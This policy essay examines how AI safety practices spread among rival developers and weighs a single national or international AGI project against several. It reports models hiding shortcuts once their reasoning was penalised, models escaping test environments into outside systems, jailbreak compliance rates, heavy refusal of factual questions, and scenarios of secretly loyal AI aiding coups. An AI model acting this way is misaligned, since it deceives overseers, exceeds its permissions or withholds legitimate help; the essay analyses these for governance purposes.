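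RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) treats the locks as a precedent for helping China make its AI safer. But safety and capability are harder to separate in AI. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's judgements of its behaviour. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped develop it partly to make AI do what people want, and it then became one of the main methods for making chatbots useful. RAND therefore suggests that cooperating on risk management and incident reporting may be safer than cooperating on technical methods.

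### How nuclear operators came to inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident also hurt utilities that had nothing to do with it. Wallace (2011), in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*, counts 100 cancelled plants and 32 years without a new licence. In December 1979 the utilities founded INPO to inspect one another's plants.

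A made-up example shows why this was worthwhile. Suppose 26 utilities each have a 1% chance a year of an accident that would close the whole industry. The chance that at least one of them has such an accident is 1 − 0.99²⁶, or 23%. A utility that made its own plants perfectly safe would lower that chance only to 22%. If it instead helped each of the other 25 halve its risk, the chance would fall to about 13%.

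The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry and described how it worked around 2010. About 20 people inspected each plant every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They spent two weeks at the plant and several more preparing and writing up their findings. INPO shared useful lessons with all its members without naming the plant.

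INPO also graded each site from 1 to 5. Once a year its president gathered the heads of all 26 utilities in a private room and read out the grades. Anyone whose plant got a 4 had to explain why on the spot, and a 5 meant a shutdown. The utilities' joint insurer charged less for plants with good grades and would probably have stopped covering a company that left INPO.

INPO's authority took time to develop, and some members challenged it during the organization's first five years. The best-known test of that authority began in December 1984, when inspectors reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees were sleeping on the job. The company's response did not satisfy INPO. The federal regulator eventually ordered the plant to shut down, and an INPO panel condemned the company's plan for restarting it. Several top executives lost their jobs.

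Wallace, a former nuclear executive, reports that a typical plant produced 63% of its maximum output in the 1980s and 91% by 2011. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from seven a year to none, and workers' radiation exposure fell by five-sixths. Government regulation continued throughout this period, so these improvements cannot all be due to INPO. The Union of Concerned Scientists has questioned whether an inspector can be impartial when the industry funds it. But the chair of the federal regulator told Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, that INPO's inspections were far more intrusive than the government's.

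There are two common explanations for why the utilities cooperated. The more important is probably that they feared another accident would end nuclear power in America. Devanney emphasizes the other, a law that made every operator help pay for a major accident at any plant, but in 1979 that law capped each operator's share at $5 million per reactor.

Utilities also had less to lose by cooperating than AI companies do. In 1979 most of them were monopolies in their own areas, so they did not lose customers by helping another utility. The commission warned that oil companies might resist similar inspections because inspectors from other companies could learn their technical secrets. AI companies also worry about rivals learning their technical secrets.

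Even in nuclear power, new companies have been reluctant to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every American utility with a nuclear plant is a member, but Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a government programme for new reactors was in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Of the others, Oklo hoped to join soon, while Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit fully. A consultant told him that new companies had not yet seen INPO's benefits and tended to regard it as red tape.

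The practice spread abroad after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, as nuclear operators around the world founded a similar association to share lessons, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026).

### Four routes

Safety practices can spread between rivals in four ways:

- **Imitation.** A company copies a rival because the practice works, or because it would look careless without it.
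- **Shared staff and research.** People take methods with them when they change jobs, and rivals read what researchers publish.
- **Pressure from customers or insurers.** A company adopts a practice to win business or get cheaper insurance.
- **Law.** A government requires the practice of everyone, which makes it a common rule.

Safety practices spread among US nuclear utilities through INPO, the industry's safety body. Utilities copied good plants, lent one another staff and paid less for insurance if they did well, and a federal regulator could shut down a plant that ignored INPO's warnings. In AI, safety practices have spread mainly through imitation and research, and the law has only recently begun to require some of them.

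### Frontier safety policies

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of if-then commitments. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would have to introduce stronger safeguards against misuse and theft. If it could not do so in time, it would pause.

OpenAI published a similar policy in December 2023, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Anthropic (2026) says its policy encouraged both companies, and calls this a race to the top. The order of events supports this claim, but there were other influences. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had helped develop the idea of such policies and was promoting it to the whole industry. The British government had also asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023.

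Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more signed later. They promised to publish a safety policy by the next summit, in February 2025, and to say which risks they would consider intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. By the end of 2025, METR counted 12 companies with published policies, so the idea had spread widely in just over two years, but not to every company that had promised to adopt it.

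Some of the safeguards spread too. In May 2025 Anthropic began using *classifiers*, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers, to block help with biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic says some other companies have since introduced similar classifiers. It also found that these safeguards did not cost very much, which probably made them easier to copy.

Governments then turned part of this voluntary practice into law. California, New York and the European Union have adopted rules requiring frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. California's law also requires large developers to follow their plans, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

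These laws set a minimum that a company cannot abandon just because a rival has done so. But companies still decide much of what goes into their plans, and the risk of being fined for breaking a promise gives them a reason to promise less.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its legal duties, while its older Preparedness Framework covers its own approach, including practices that go further than the law. Anthropic divides its policies in a similar way. If competition leads either company to weaken its voluntary policy, the legal requirements will remain.

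### What researchers share

People who work on AI safety often move between rivals. Jan Leike, for instance, worked at DeepMind, then helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, and joined Anthropic in 2024. Employees of different frontier AI companies have also signed a joint public statement. A July copy of the signatures in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) lists 1,134 people, 267 of them anonymous.

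In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results. Anthropic found that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were too willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of questions in one test of factual accuracy, although they made fewer false statements as a result. The exchange was more like INPO's work than most cooperation in AI is, but it covered finished models, not how the companies worked.

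Companies can also learn from one another's mistakes. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described an error in training one of its models. It had meant to penalize the model for taking shortcuts, but accidentally applied the penalty to the reasoning the model wrote before acting. The number of shortcuts the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer that looked only at the written reasoning could have thought the model was behaving better.

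OpenAI researchers had published a similar result in March 2025, after penalizing a model for writing that it planned to cheat. Google already had a policy against penalizing what its models wrote in their reasoning, but it did so by accident. Its report may therefore be useful to rivals mainly as a reason to check that their training systems work as intended.

Google's disclosure resembles the American disclosure of nuclear locks in that it helps other developers avoid a dangerous mistake but probably does not help them build a more capable model. Companies have less reason to publish a safety method that also makes their products better.

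Several companies have also reported similar accidents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. These failures were correlated, since at least three rivals had inadequate controls on their tests. But all three have now published warnings that other developers can use.

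### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a model for a limited time and saw little of how a company worked. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff members access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared the evaluators to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. It can require narrow redactions in the evaluators' reports but cannot veto the reports.

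A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

OpenAI appears to have copied Anthropic, but it might have let evaluators in anyway. Both companies had promised the White House in September that they would use outside auditors, and OpenAI was under pressure after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

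METR now has people inside two of the leading companies. If confidentiality rules allow it, they could notice that one company has solved a problem that the other still has, much as INPO's inspectors do. But if METR has a blind spot, it will overlook the same problem at both companies. The evaluators also have less power than INPO. They can embarrass a company by publishing what they find, but they cannot raise its insurance premiums, and no regulator has promised to act on their reports.

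daily.dev reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, test their models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to this. But the White House is not publishing its framework for evaluating the abilities of frontier models, according to the Center for AI Safety, so developers elsewhere cannot copy it.

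### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino describes four layers of checks that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into other systems without permission.
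2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. These meetings could spread good practices, because a company that had solved a problem could tell the others how.

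The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". David Sacks, one of Trump's advisers, thought the companies were already taking responsibility.

INPO's members faced moral pressure, but they also depended on an insurer that knew their grades and a regulator that could close their plants. The National Commission also gives an example of self-policing that failed. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC ended the programme in 2008, after banks such as Bear Stearns had badly underestimated the danger of a fall in house prices, and its chairman called the programme "fundamentally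 flawed".

The accord might still change what companies do, since each signatory can now point out that a rival has no outside auditor. But as Gan noted, it doesn't limit how fast they develop AI.

### Customers and insurers

Customers can barely judge how well a developer protects against AI disasters, so they have done little to spread such protection. Insurers have more reason to care, since they would have to pay for at least some of the damage. They could refuse to cover a developer that had no outside audit, or charge it more.

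In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several insurers, including AIG and WR Berkley, had asked American regulators to let them exclude claims involving AI from business policies. Insurers can price nuclear accidents partly because they know each plant's grade and have decades of operating records. They have nothing comparable for an AI system that escapes control, and nobody would be left to pay the claims after a large enough disaster.

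### Promises that depend on rivals

Practices that weaken safety can spread too. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

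Anthropic added a similar exception to its policy in October 2024, before OpenAI did. Google DeepMind wrote in its policy in early 2025 that one company's security measures would be worth much less to society if others did not adopt them.

The reasoning makes sense for some risks. If criminals can already get dangerous help from one company's model, they gain little when a second company relaxes its safeguards. But a clause like OpenAI's could let the least careful company lower the standard for the whole industry. For example, if four careful companies had safeguards rated 80 out of 100 and a fifth released a dangerous model with safeguards rated 40, the clause could let the other four drop to 41. The reasoning also fails for loss of control, because each additional uncontrolled system is a new danger.

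Anthropic changed its policy more fundamentally in February 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to keeping the risks from its own models acceptably low whatever its rivals did, and to pausing if necessary. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following its recommendations for the industry on its own.

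It gave several reasons. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act. Governments had also moved slowly, and some of the planned safeguards, such as protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company to achieve. Semafor quotes an executive as saying it did not make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

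The new policy says what Anthropic will do in three situations. The first two apply only to *highly capable* models, roughly those that could replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment | Will it delay if necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| It is clearly ahead of all competitors | Make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe | Yes, while it has a significant lead |
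| All competitors with such models have strong safeguards | Match or exceed their safeguards | Yes |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The table leaves out the situation in which formal models predict the most danger, a close race with at least one careless competitor. Anthropic says it remains free to pause in such a race and would strongly consider it, but it has not committed to pausing.

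GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause but did not lower any of its existing safeguards. The company also added regular public reports on its models' risks. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders still think Anthropic broke its word, and some now consider such promises worthless.

Anthropic may be right that if one careful company paused, the careless ones would be left in front. But every company can make the same argument about its rivals, and if they all accept it, nobody will pause. In its revision, Anthropic kept safeguards that it could maintain even if its rivals did not, and dropped the commitment most likely to make it fall behind.

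### Promises and conduct

Publishing a policy does not show that a company follows it. In its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic found that it had completed one set of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of other tests. It judged that these lapses posed little risk. It also extended the permitted interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that the shorter deadline led to rushed work.

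OpenAI is a more serious example. It had one of the earliest safety policies, but on the day that companies signed the White House accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

Independent ratings try to compare companies more systematically. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns for stricter control of AI, has outside experts grade developers in its *AI Safety Index*. The numbers work like an American grade point average, in which 4 is an A and 0 is an F:

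| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (C−) | 2.08 (C) |
| xAI | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) |
| Meta | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) |
| Z.ai | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) |
| Alibaba | Not rated | 0.98 (D−) |

If safety practices were spreading, the lowest-graded companies should be catching up. Z.ai and DeepSeek improved the most, but xAI and Meta barely changed. The institute also revised some criteria between the two editions, so small changes in grades mean little. In both editions, no company got better than a D for its plans to prevent AI from causing an existential catastrophe. These grades predate the accord and the embedded evaluators.

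The ratings depend heavily on what companies disclose, so they partly measure openness. The same problem affects *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang and colleagues, 2025), which scored 16 companies on promises they had made since 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. For protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero, though some of them may have had good security that they didn't disclose.

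Companies seem to have most widely adopted the safety practices that are cheap and easy for outsiders to check, such as publishing a safety policy. Protecting model weights is expensive, and outsiders can hardly tell whether a company has done it well.

### Chinese developers

Chinese companies have made many of the same promises. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, was one of the original signatories in Seoul. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed similar domestic safety commitments, which included testing their models for dangers. But METR counted 12 companies with published frontier safety policies, and none of them was Chinese.

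China has relied more on law. Since 2023 it has required companies to assess the security of many public AI services and register them with the government. American companies had no equivalent national requirement. The Chinese rules were designed largely to control what chatbots say, including about politics, so a model that passes the assessment might still help someone make a weapon. A Chinese government framework published in September 2025 discussed weapons and loss of control over AI, but was not binding.

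Some evidence suggests that Chinese models had weaker safeguards in practice. In September 2025 CAISI tested DeepSeek's models with a common *jailbreak*, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The gap was very large, though CAISI is part of the US government, which competes with China, and Chinese developers have released many models since then.

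Safety practices are also harder to copy when a company publishes its model's weights. A Chinese developer could copy Anthropic's classifiers for its own website, but they would not protect copies of the model that users run elsewhere. The developer would need safeguards that users could not easily remove from the model, such as leaving information about dangerous viruses out of the training data.

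American and Chinese companies have fewer ways to exchange staff, and DeepSeek is unlikely to let an American auditor work inside the company, but published research still spreads easily between the two countries. The two governments have also begun to talk about AI safety, which their leaders discussed in Beijing in 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*. Sharing incident reports, as RAND suggests, would be a modest first step, since several American companies already publish theirs.

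## Would a single project be safer than several?

AI companies have copied one another's less demanding safety practices, but Anthropic no longer promises to pause when a careless rival is close behind. A single project would have no such rival, so nobody would need to make that promise. Some people therefore want the United States to merge its frontier developers, or to shut down all but the leader.

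How many AI projects there should be is a separate question from who should own them, because a government could own five competing laboratories, and five private companies could merge into one. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, state control became a public issue in early 2026, when the Pentagon clashed with Anthropic over military uses of AI. In October, Ackerman (2026) argued in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* that oligarchs should not control such a dangerous technology.

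### The case for one project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a single project in June 2024. "Imagine if we had developed atomic bombs by letting Uber just improvise," he wrote in "IV. The Project," part of *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, possibly as a joint venture in which AI companies worked with the Pentagon much as Boeing does. He presented this mainly as a forecast, but he also thought it was the least bad way to build *superintelligence*, meaning AI much smarter than people.

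Aschenbrenner's argument about safety concerns the period when AI systems do most AI research and capabilities grow very quickly. Suppose tests of a new model look ambiguous, and waiting three months before the next training run would help researchers understand why. A project with a large lead could wait and still be ahead. Competing companies would have to agree to wait, and he expected at least some of them to neglect safety. He also doubted that regulators could keep up with a situation that changed every week.

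Aschenbrenner also worried about theft. If a spy copies a model's weights, the original developer's precautions no longer matter, because the thief decides how carefully to use the model. He wrote that private AI efforts "might as well be directly delivering superintelligence to the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party. He thought that stopping the most capable spies would require extreme vetting, constant monitoring of staff and physical protection for data centres, and that only a government could provide some of these.

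Finally, he thought that no chief executive should control something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. Courts, elections and laws have long restrained the American military, and nobody tries to restrain it further by giving private companies nuclear weapons. He thought relying on start-ups was closer to "praying for the best", though he did not claim that officials would necessarily be competent.

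The US government may already have the legal power to create a single project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept defence contracts and control the supply of essential materials and facilities. By reserving enough computing power for its own project, the government could in effect ban frontier training elsewhere. But in December 2026 the American companies were still separate.

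The argument about racing is the strongest of the three, because a merger would remove each company's closest competitors.

### Would China speed up?

In Forethought's analysis of a single Western project, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson agree that such a project would probably reduce racing within the United States, but they are much less sure about its effect on the race with China.

Suppose the United States is three months ahead of China, and pooling its companies' chips would let it reach AGI four months sooner. If China didn't respond, the American lead would grow to seven months. But Chinese leaders might take the merger as a sign that Washington was trying to win outright, and merge their own companies in response. If that let China reach AGI six months sooner, the American lead would shrink to one month. Both countries would also have less time for safety research before reaching AGI.

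The merged project might not gain four months. Hadshar and Davidson expect it to have more bureaucracy and perhaps less innovation. They think racing between the two countries would probably intensify, though it might not if China lacked the chips to compete or took longer to merge its companies.

We can only guess how Chinese leaders would react to a merger of American AI companies, because there is little evidence. Their reaction would depend more on how large they believe the American lead is than on its true size. American companies keep their best models in-house, so Chinese leaders who saw them merge might overestimate the lead and panic, or underestimate it and try to catch up.

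### Would one project be harder to steal from?

A single project would probably be easier to defend than several. But security also depends on how many employees an attacker could bribe and how many buildings they could break into, and a very large project might have more of each than several smaller ones combined. Foreign governments might also attack it early, before its defences were ready.

Hadshar and Davidson distinguish between weaker and stronger thieves. Better security would shut out criminal groups and weaker states, which have limited skills and money. China has far more of both, and it would want the weights even more if they belonged to a national project. A merger would therefore probably do more to keep models away from terrorists than from the Chinese government.

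The government could also protect separate companies by setting strict security standards or providing the security itself. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including former government hackers, found severe security weaknesses that need fixing with or without a national project. The risk of theft is therefore a good reason for the government to help secure AI companies, but it is a reason to merge them only if the government can't secure several at once. Hadshar and Davidson, who say they are not security experts, see no reason in principle why it couldn't.

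### How a few people could use AI to seize power

Even a dictator needs soldiers to carry out his orders, officials to run the government, and workers to keep the economy going, and some of them may refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could remove this check on his power in three ways.

A leader could replace people with AI systems that obey only him. This is most dangerous in the military, where robots could replace soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out, so the leader might not need to control the whole army.

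AI systems could also have secret loyalties. Suppose a chief executive orders the AI systems that do his company's research to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation builds the one after it and passes on the loyalty. Years later, a military that has never dealt with him directly might buy robots that have passed every test but would join his coup.

Finally, a few people could have much better AI than anyone else. Davidson and colleagues expect the largest AI company to be able to perform about 10²³ operations a second by 2030. Estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI systems were as efficient as brains, the company could run between one million and 10 billion at once. Its executives might be the only people with unrestricted access, since they would no longer need human researchers. They could use these systems to design weapons, break into military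 networks or plan a political campaign.

People who seize power may not have set out to do so. In one of the report's scenarios, the US government creates a single AGI project in 2030 and gives its director very broad authority. He gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He then begins to fear that the Pentagon will turn his technology into a weapon, and his AI adviser suggests giving all future systems a secret loyalty.

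One of Aschenbrenner's reasons for trusting American institutions is that generals refuse illegal orders. This argument about the chain of command is weaker if AI systems replace the people who might refuse, because a government project and a private company would both lose much of that protection.

### What rivals can prevent, and what they can't

Companies with similar abilities make a coup harder, because they can check one another's models for secret loyalties and have to sell good models to keep up. If a single project were far ahead, outside auditors would have weaker tools, and the project's own AI might be disloyal too. An army that buys from several developers can also use one developer's systems to watch another's.

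This last protection depends on where the AI comes from. If five manufacturers build military robots but all use one project's models, a secret loyalty in those models could affect all five manufacturers' robots.

Rivals could also fall behind quickly. Davidson and colleagues cite a forecast by Davidson, who gives a 40% chance that the first four months after AI takes over AI research will bring as much progress as three recent years. That would be nine times the recent pace, so a three-week lead would equal about six months of progress at the old rate. Today's close competitors might then be unable to check the leader.

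Having several developers also does less to stop a president who wants an obedient army. If one company refused to build it, he could ask another. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend rules that apply however many developers there are, such as barring any one person from directing enough military AI to stage a coup. They also want AI systems to refuse to help anyone build a secret loyalty into an AI.

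The report is about AI much more capable than any that existed in April 2025, and it does not estimate how many leaders would try to seize power if they could. Its advice on mergers still follows from the mechanisms it describes. It says governments should avoid a single project unless they need one to reduce other risks. If they create one, they should let several organisations sell access to its models and have legislators, courts and ideally allied countries oversee it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes two more safeguards, a separate team to monitor risks and a plan for responding to an attempted power grab from inside the project.

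### Why Hadshar and Davidson lean against a merger

Hadshar and Davidson lean against a merger mainly because it would concentrate power. Officials could write checks and balances into a single project, but the project would not need those checks to survive in the way that a company needs customers. Once it became very powerful, it might ignore them.

Their conclusion depends partly on how likely they think people are to lose control of AI. They put the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, lower than many other researchers do. Suppose a merger would halve that risk but add 5 percentage points to the chance of a permanent dictatorship, and that both outcomes are equally bad. Someone who puts the risk of losing control at 8% would expect the merger to reduce it by 4 points, which is less than the added risk of dictatorship, so the merger would be slightly harmful. Someone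 who puts it at 40% would expect a 20-point reduction and should support the merger.

They would also change their minds if governments proved unable to regulate competing companies, or if someone designed a single project that could not abuse its power. They expect the quality of either arrangement to matter more than the choice between a single project and several. For example, a merged project with strong outside oversight could be safer than several companies under badly designed rules.

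Rising training costs alone don't mean the industry will merge into a single project, though some people expect this and therefore consider the debate pointless. If training a frontier model costs $100 billion and the market is worth $250 billion, two companies could each pay for one and make a profit. A company that automated AI research first might still leave everyone else behind. To prevent this, a government could require the leader to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the computing power used for its best one.

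### The case for spreading AI widely

Some opponents of concentration want to go much further than keeping a few companies separate. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, writes that "Safety is error correction" and that medicine, aviation and engineering improved because talented people could openly challenge assumptions. He proposes a shared research organisation where scientists from many institutions could work at the frontier. The R Street Institute, in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), notes that people also called for central control of earlier information technologies, always in the name of safety, jobs or a similar goal.

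Aviation is a good example of learning from mistakes, but the harm from a crash is local, and authorities can ground every aircraft of a faulty type.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that people should speed up technologies that favour defence, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and secure software, so that defenders need less protection from a central authority. He reported nine polls of his Twitter followers, who are not a representative sample. In every poll, most respondents would rather delay highly advanced AI by ten years than let a single company, government or international body monopolise it. But Buterin doubted that many equally powerful AI developers would stay equal, because he had seen how hard it was to keep Ethereum decentralised.

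The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject concentration for a different reason. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that safeguards inside a model often can't distinguish good uses from bad ones. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it is for marketing or fraud, while a spam filter can catch a fraudulent email whichever model wrote it. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put most defences outside the model. They also argue that restricting AI to a few developers would create single points of failure and leave society unprepared if a restricted model got out. They expect AI to change the world over decades, which would give people time to build these defences.

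The usual reply is that spreading AI widely also arms malicious users. Situational Awareness warns that if American companies published everything, China could use superintelligence with less caution and terrorists could use it to design weapons. Openness is much safer where defenders can react quickly. A spam filter can block millions of emails within hours, but a new virus may spread for months before a vaccine is ready.

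Merging the American companies would not fix this problem, however, because it would not stop the Chinese developer of the best open model from publishing another. The current one is only about three months behind the frontier, though Aschenbrenner expected open models to lag by a couple of years.

People can also disperse some abilities and restrict others. Davidson and colleagues would widely share AI's help with strategy, so that no one gains an overwhelming advantage. They would first give defenders the ability to find software flaws, and they would restrict weapons research, with several parts of government watching it. Even some of the people most worried about losing control of AI want to avoid a single winner. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario behind Gan's figures, wants to spread power across more companies and countries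 while slowing development.

### One bad project or one good one?

A reader commenting on Forethought's analysis compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are safe and others are catastrophic. More projects mean more draws, much as in the earlier calculation with five developers. The reader added that if destroying is easier than protecting, a safe AGI that arrives three months before a dangerous one may not be able to stop it.

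One of the analysis's authors replied that a good project might make the others safer. It could find and share a way to control very capable AI, or produce convincing evidence that ordinary training methods are dangerous. It could also show that careful development is commercially viable, which would leave other companies without an excuse for being careless.

Suppose each project has an independent 40% chance of learning to control its AI. With five projects, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%, but the chance that all five do is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. Five projects are therefore much safer than one if a single success is enough to protect everyone, but much more dangerous if a single failure is enough to ruin everyone.

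The reader doubted that a company would hand valuable secrets to its competitors. The author answered that it could still use its safe AI to test whether other companies' systems were dangerous. He thought that for the next few years, one good project would probably do more good than one bad project could do harm, but that this could reverse once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world. That seems a reasonable way to combine the two arguments, though he gave no clear date for changing course. If the projects used similar training methods, both of the five-project figures would also move closer to 40%.

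### An Intelsat for AGI

To keep one country or person from controlling a single project, several governments could run it together. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, supports a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he describes a civilian project that would pool resources from many countries and companies.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recommends the example of Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network. The United States had the best technology and could have acted alone, but it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War. It started with 60.1% of the votes, and the rules guaranteed it would always have at least 50.5%.

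Important decisions also needed another 12.5% of the votes, so at least some European countries had to agree. On budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that share, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them forever. In practice, most decisions were unanimous. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969.

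In 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill adapted these rules in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. Other countries, including China, could join later. Members would ban large training runs outside the project unless the project approved them. Countries that stayed out but respected the ban would receive a share of the profits and a promise that the project would not violate their sovereignty.

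The United States would have 52% of the votes and the other eight founders 15% between them. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major ones, such as when to deploy a model or what values to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The United States would be almost 15 percentage points short, so it would need all eight of the other founders or some votes from later members. But the other members could not pass anything against its wishes, because together they would have only 48%.

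Two physical safeguards would back up these rules. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. The project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, perhaps with a method called *Shamir's secret sharing*. In the simplest version of this method, the secret is the point where a straight line crosses an axis, and each country knows one other point on the line. One country can't find the secret alone, because infinitely many lines pass through its point, but any two countries can combine their points to draw the line. With more complicated curves, the project could require six countries, or any other number, to combine their points.

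Splitting the weights would protect them in storage, but someone must combine them to run the model, and whoever controls the data centre where this happens might keep them. MacAskill also suspects that the United States would reject shared kill switches. Alternatively, each founder could own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those.

Allies might have less influence than these rules suggest. In *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a critic of a similar consortium doubts that democracies other than the United States would have any real say. Involving more governments would also create more places from which the technology could be stolen. In a comment on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, a reader argued that keeping the technology from spreading might be impossible, which could be enough to rule out the idea.

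Intelsat's founders also promised to renegotiate, and they did, limiting the United States to 40% of the votes from 1973. MacAskill's treaty includes a similar promise, to agree on permanent rules within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. But satellites did not give the United States the power to ignore its partners. Superintelligence might give a country that power, and the country would then have much less reason to honour such a promise.

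Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would happen if the first AGI project became so powerful that it was in effect a world government. A private company is the least likely to become that powerful, because its own government could seize it first. Other countries might restrain a national project by threatening war or cutting off its chips. An international project would be harder to restrain from outside, since it would include more of the world's armies and perhaps the whole chip supply chain. Its safety would depend on whether its members were willing to stop one another.

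MacAskill tentatively supports an international project, but he has become more hesitant. He now thinks that AI may improve itself less explosively than he had expected, and that ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make it safe.

*Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) suggests that countries other than the United States and China pool their data, money and computing power to develop AI jointly. It says that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in those countries. Pooling resources would give these countries more influence over AI without asking the United States or China, the two leaders, to give up any control, but it would also add another competitor.

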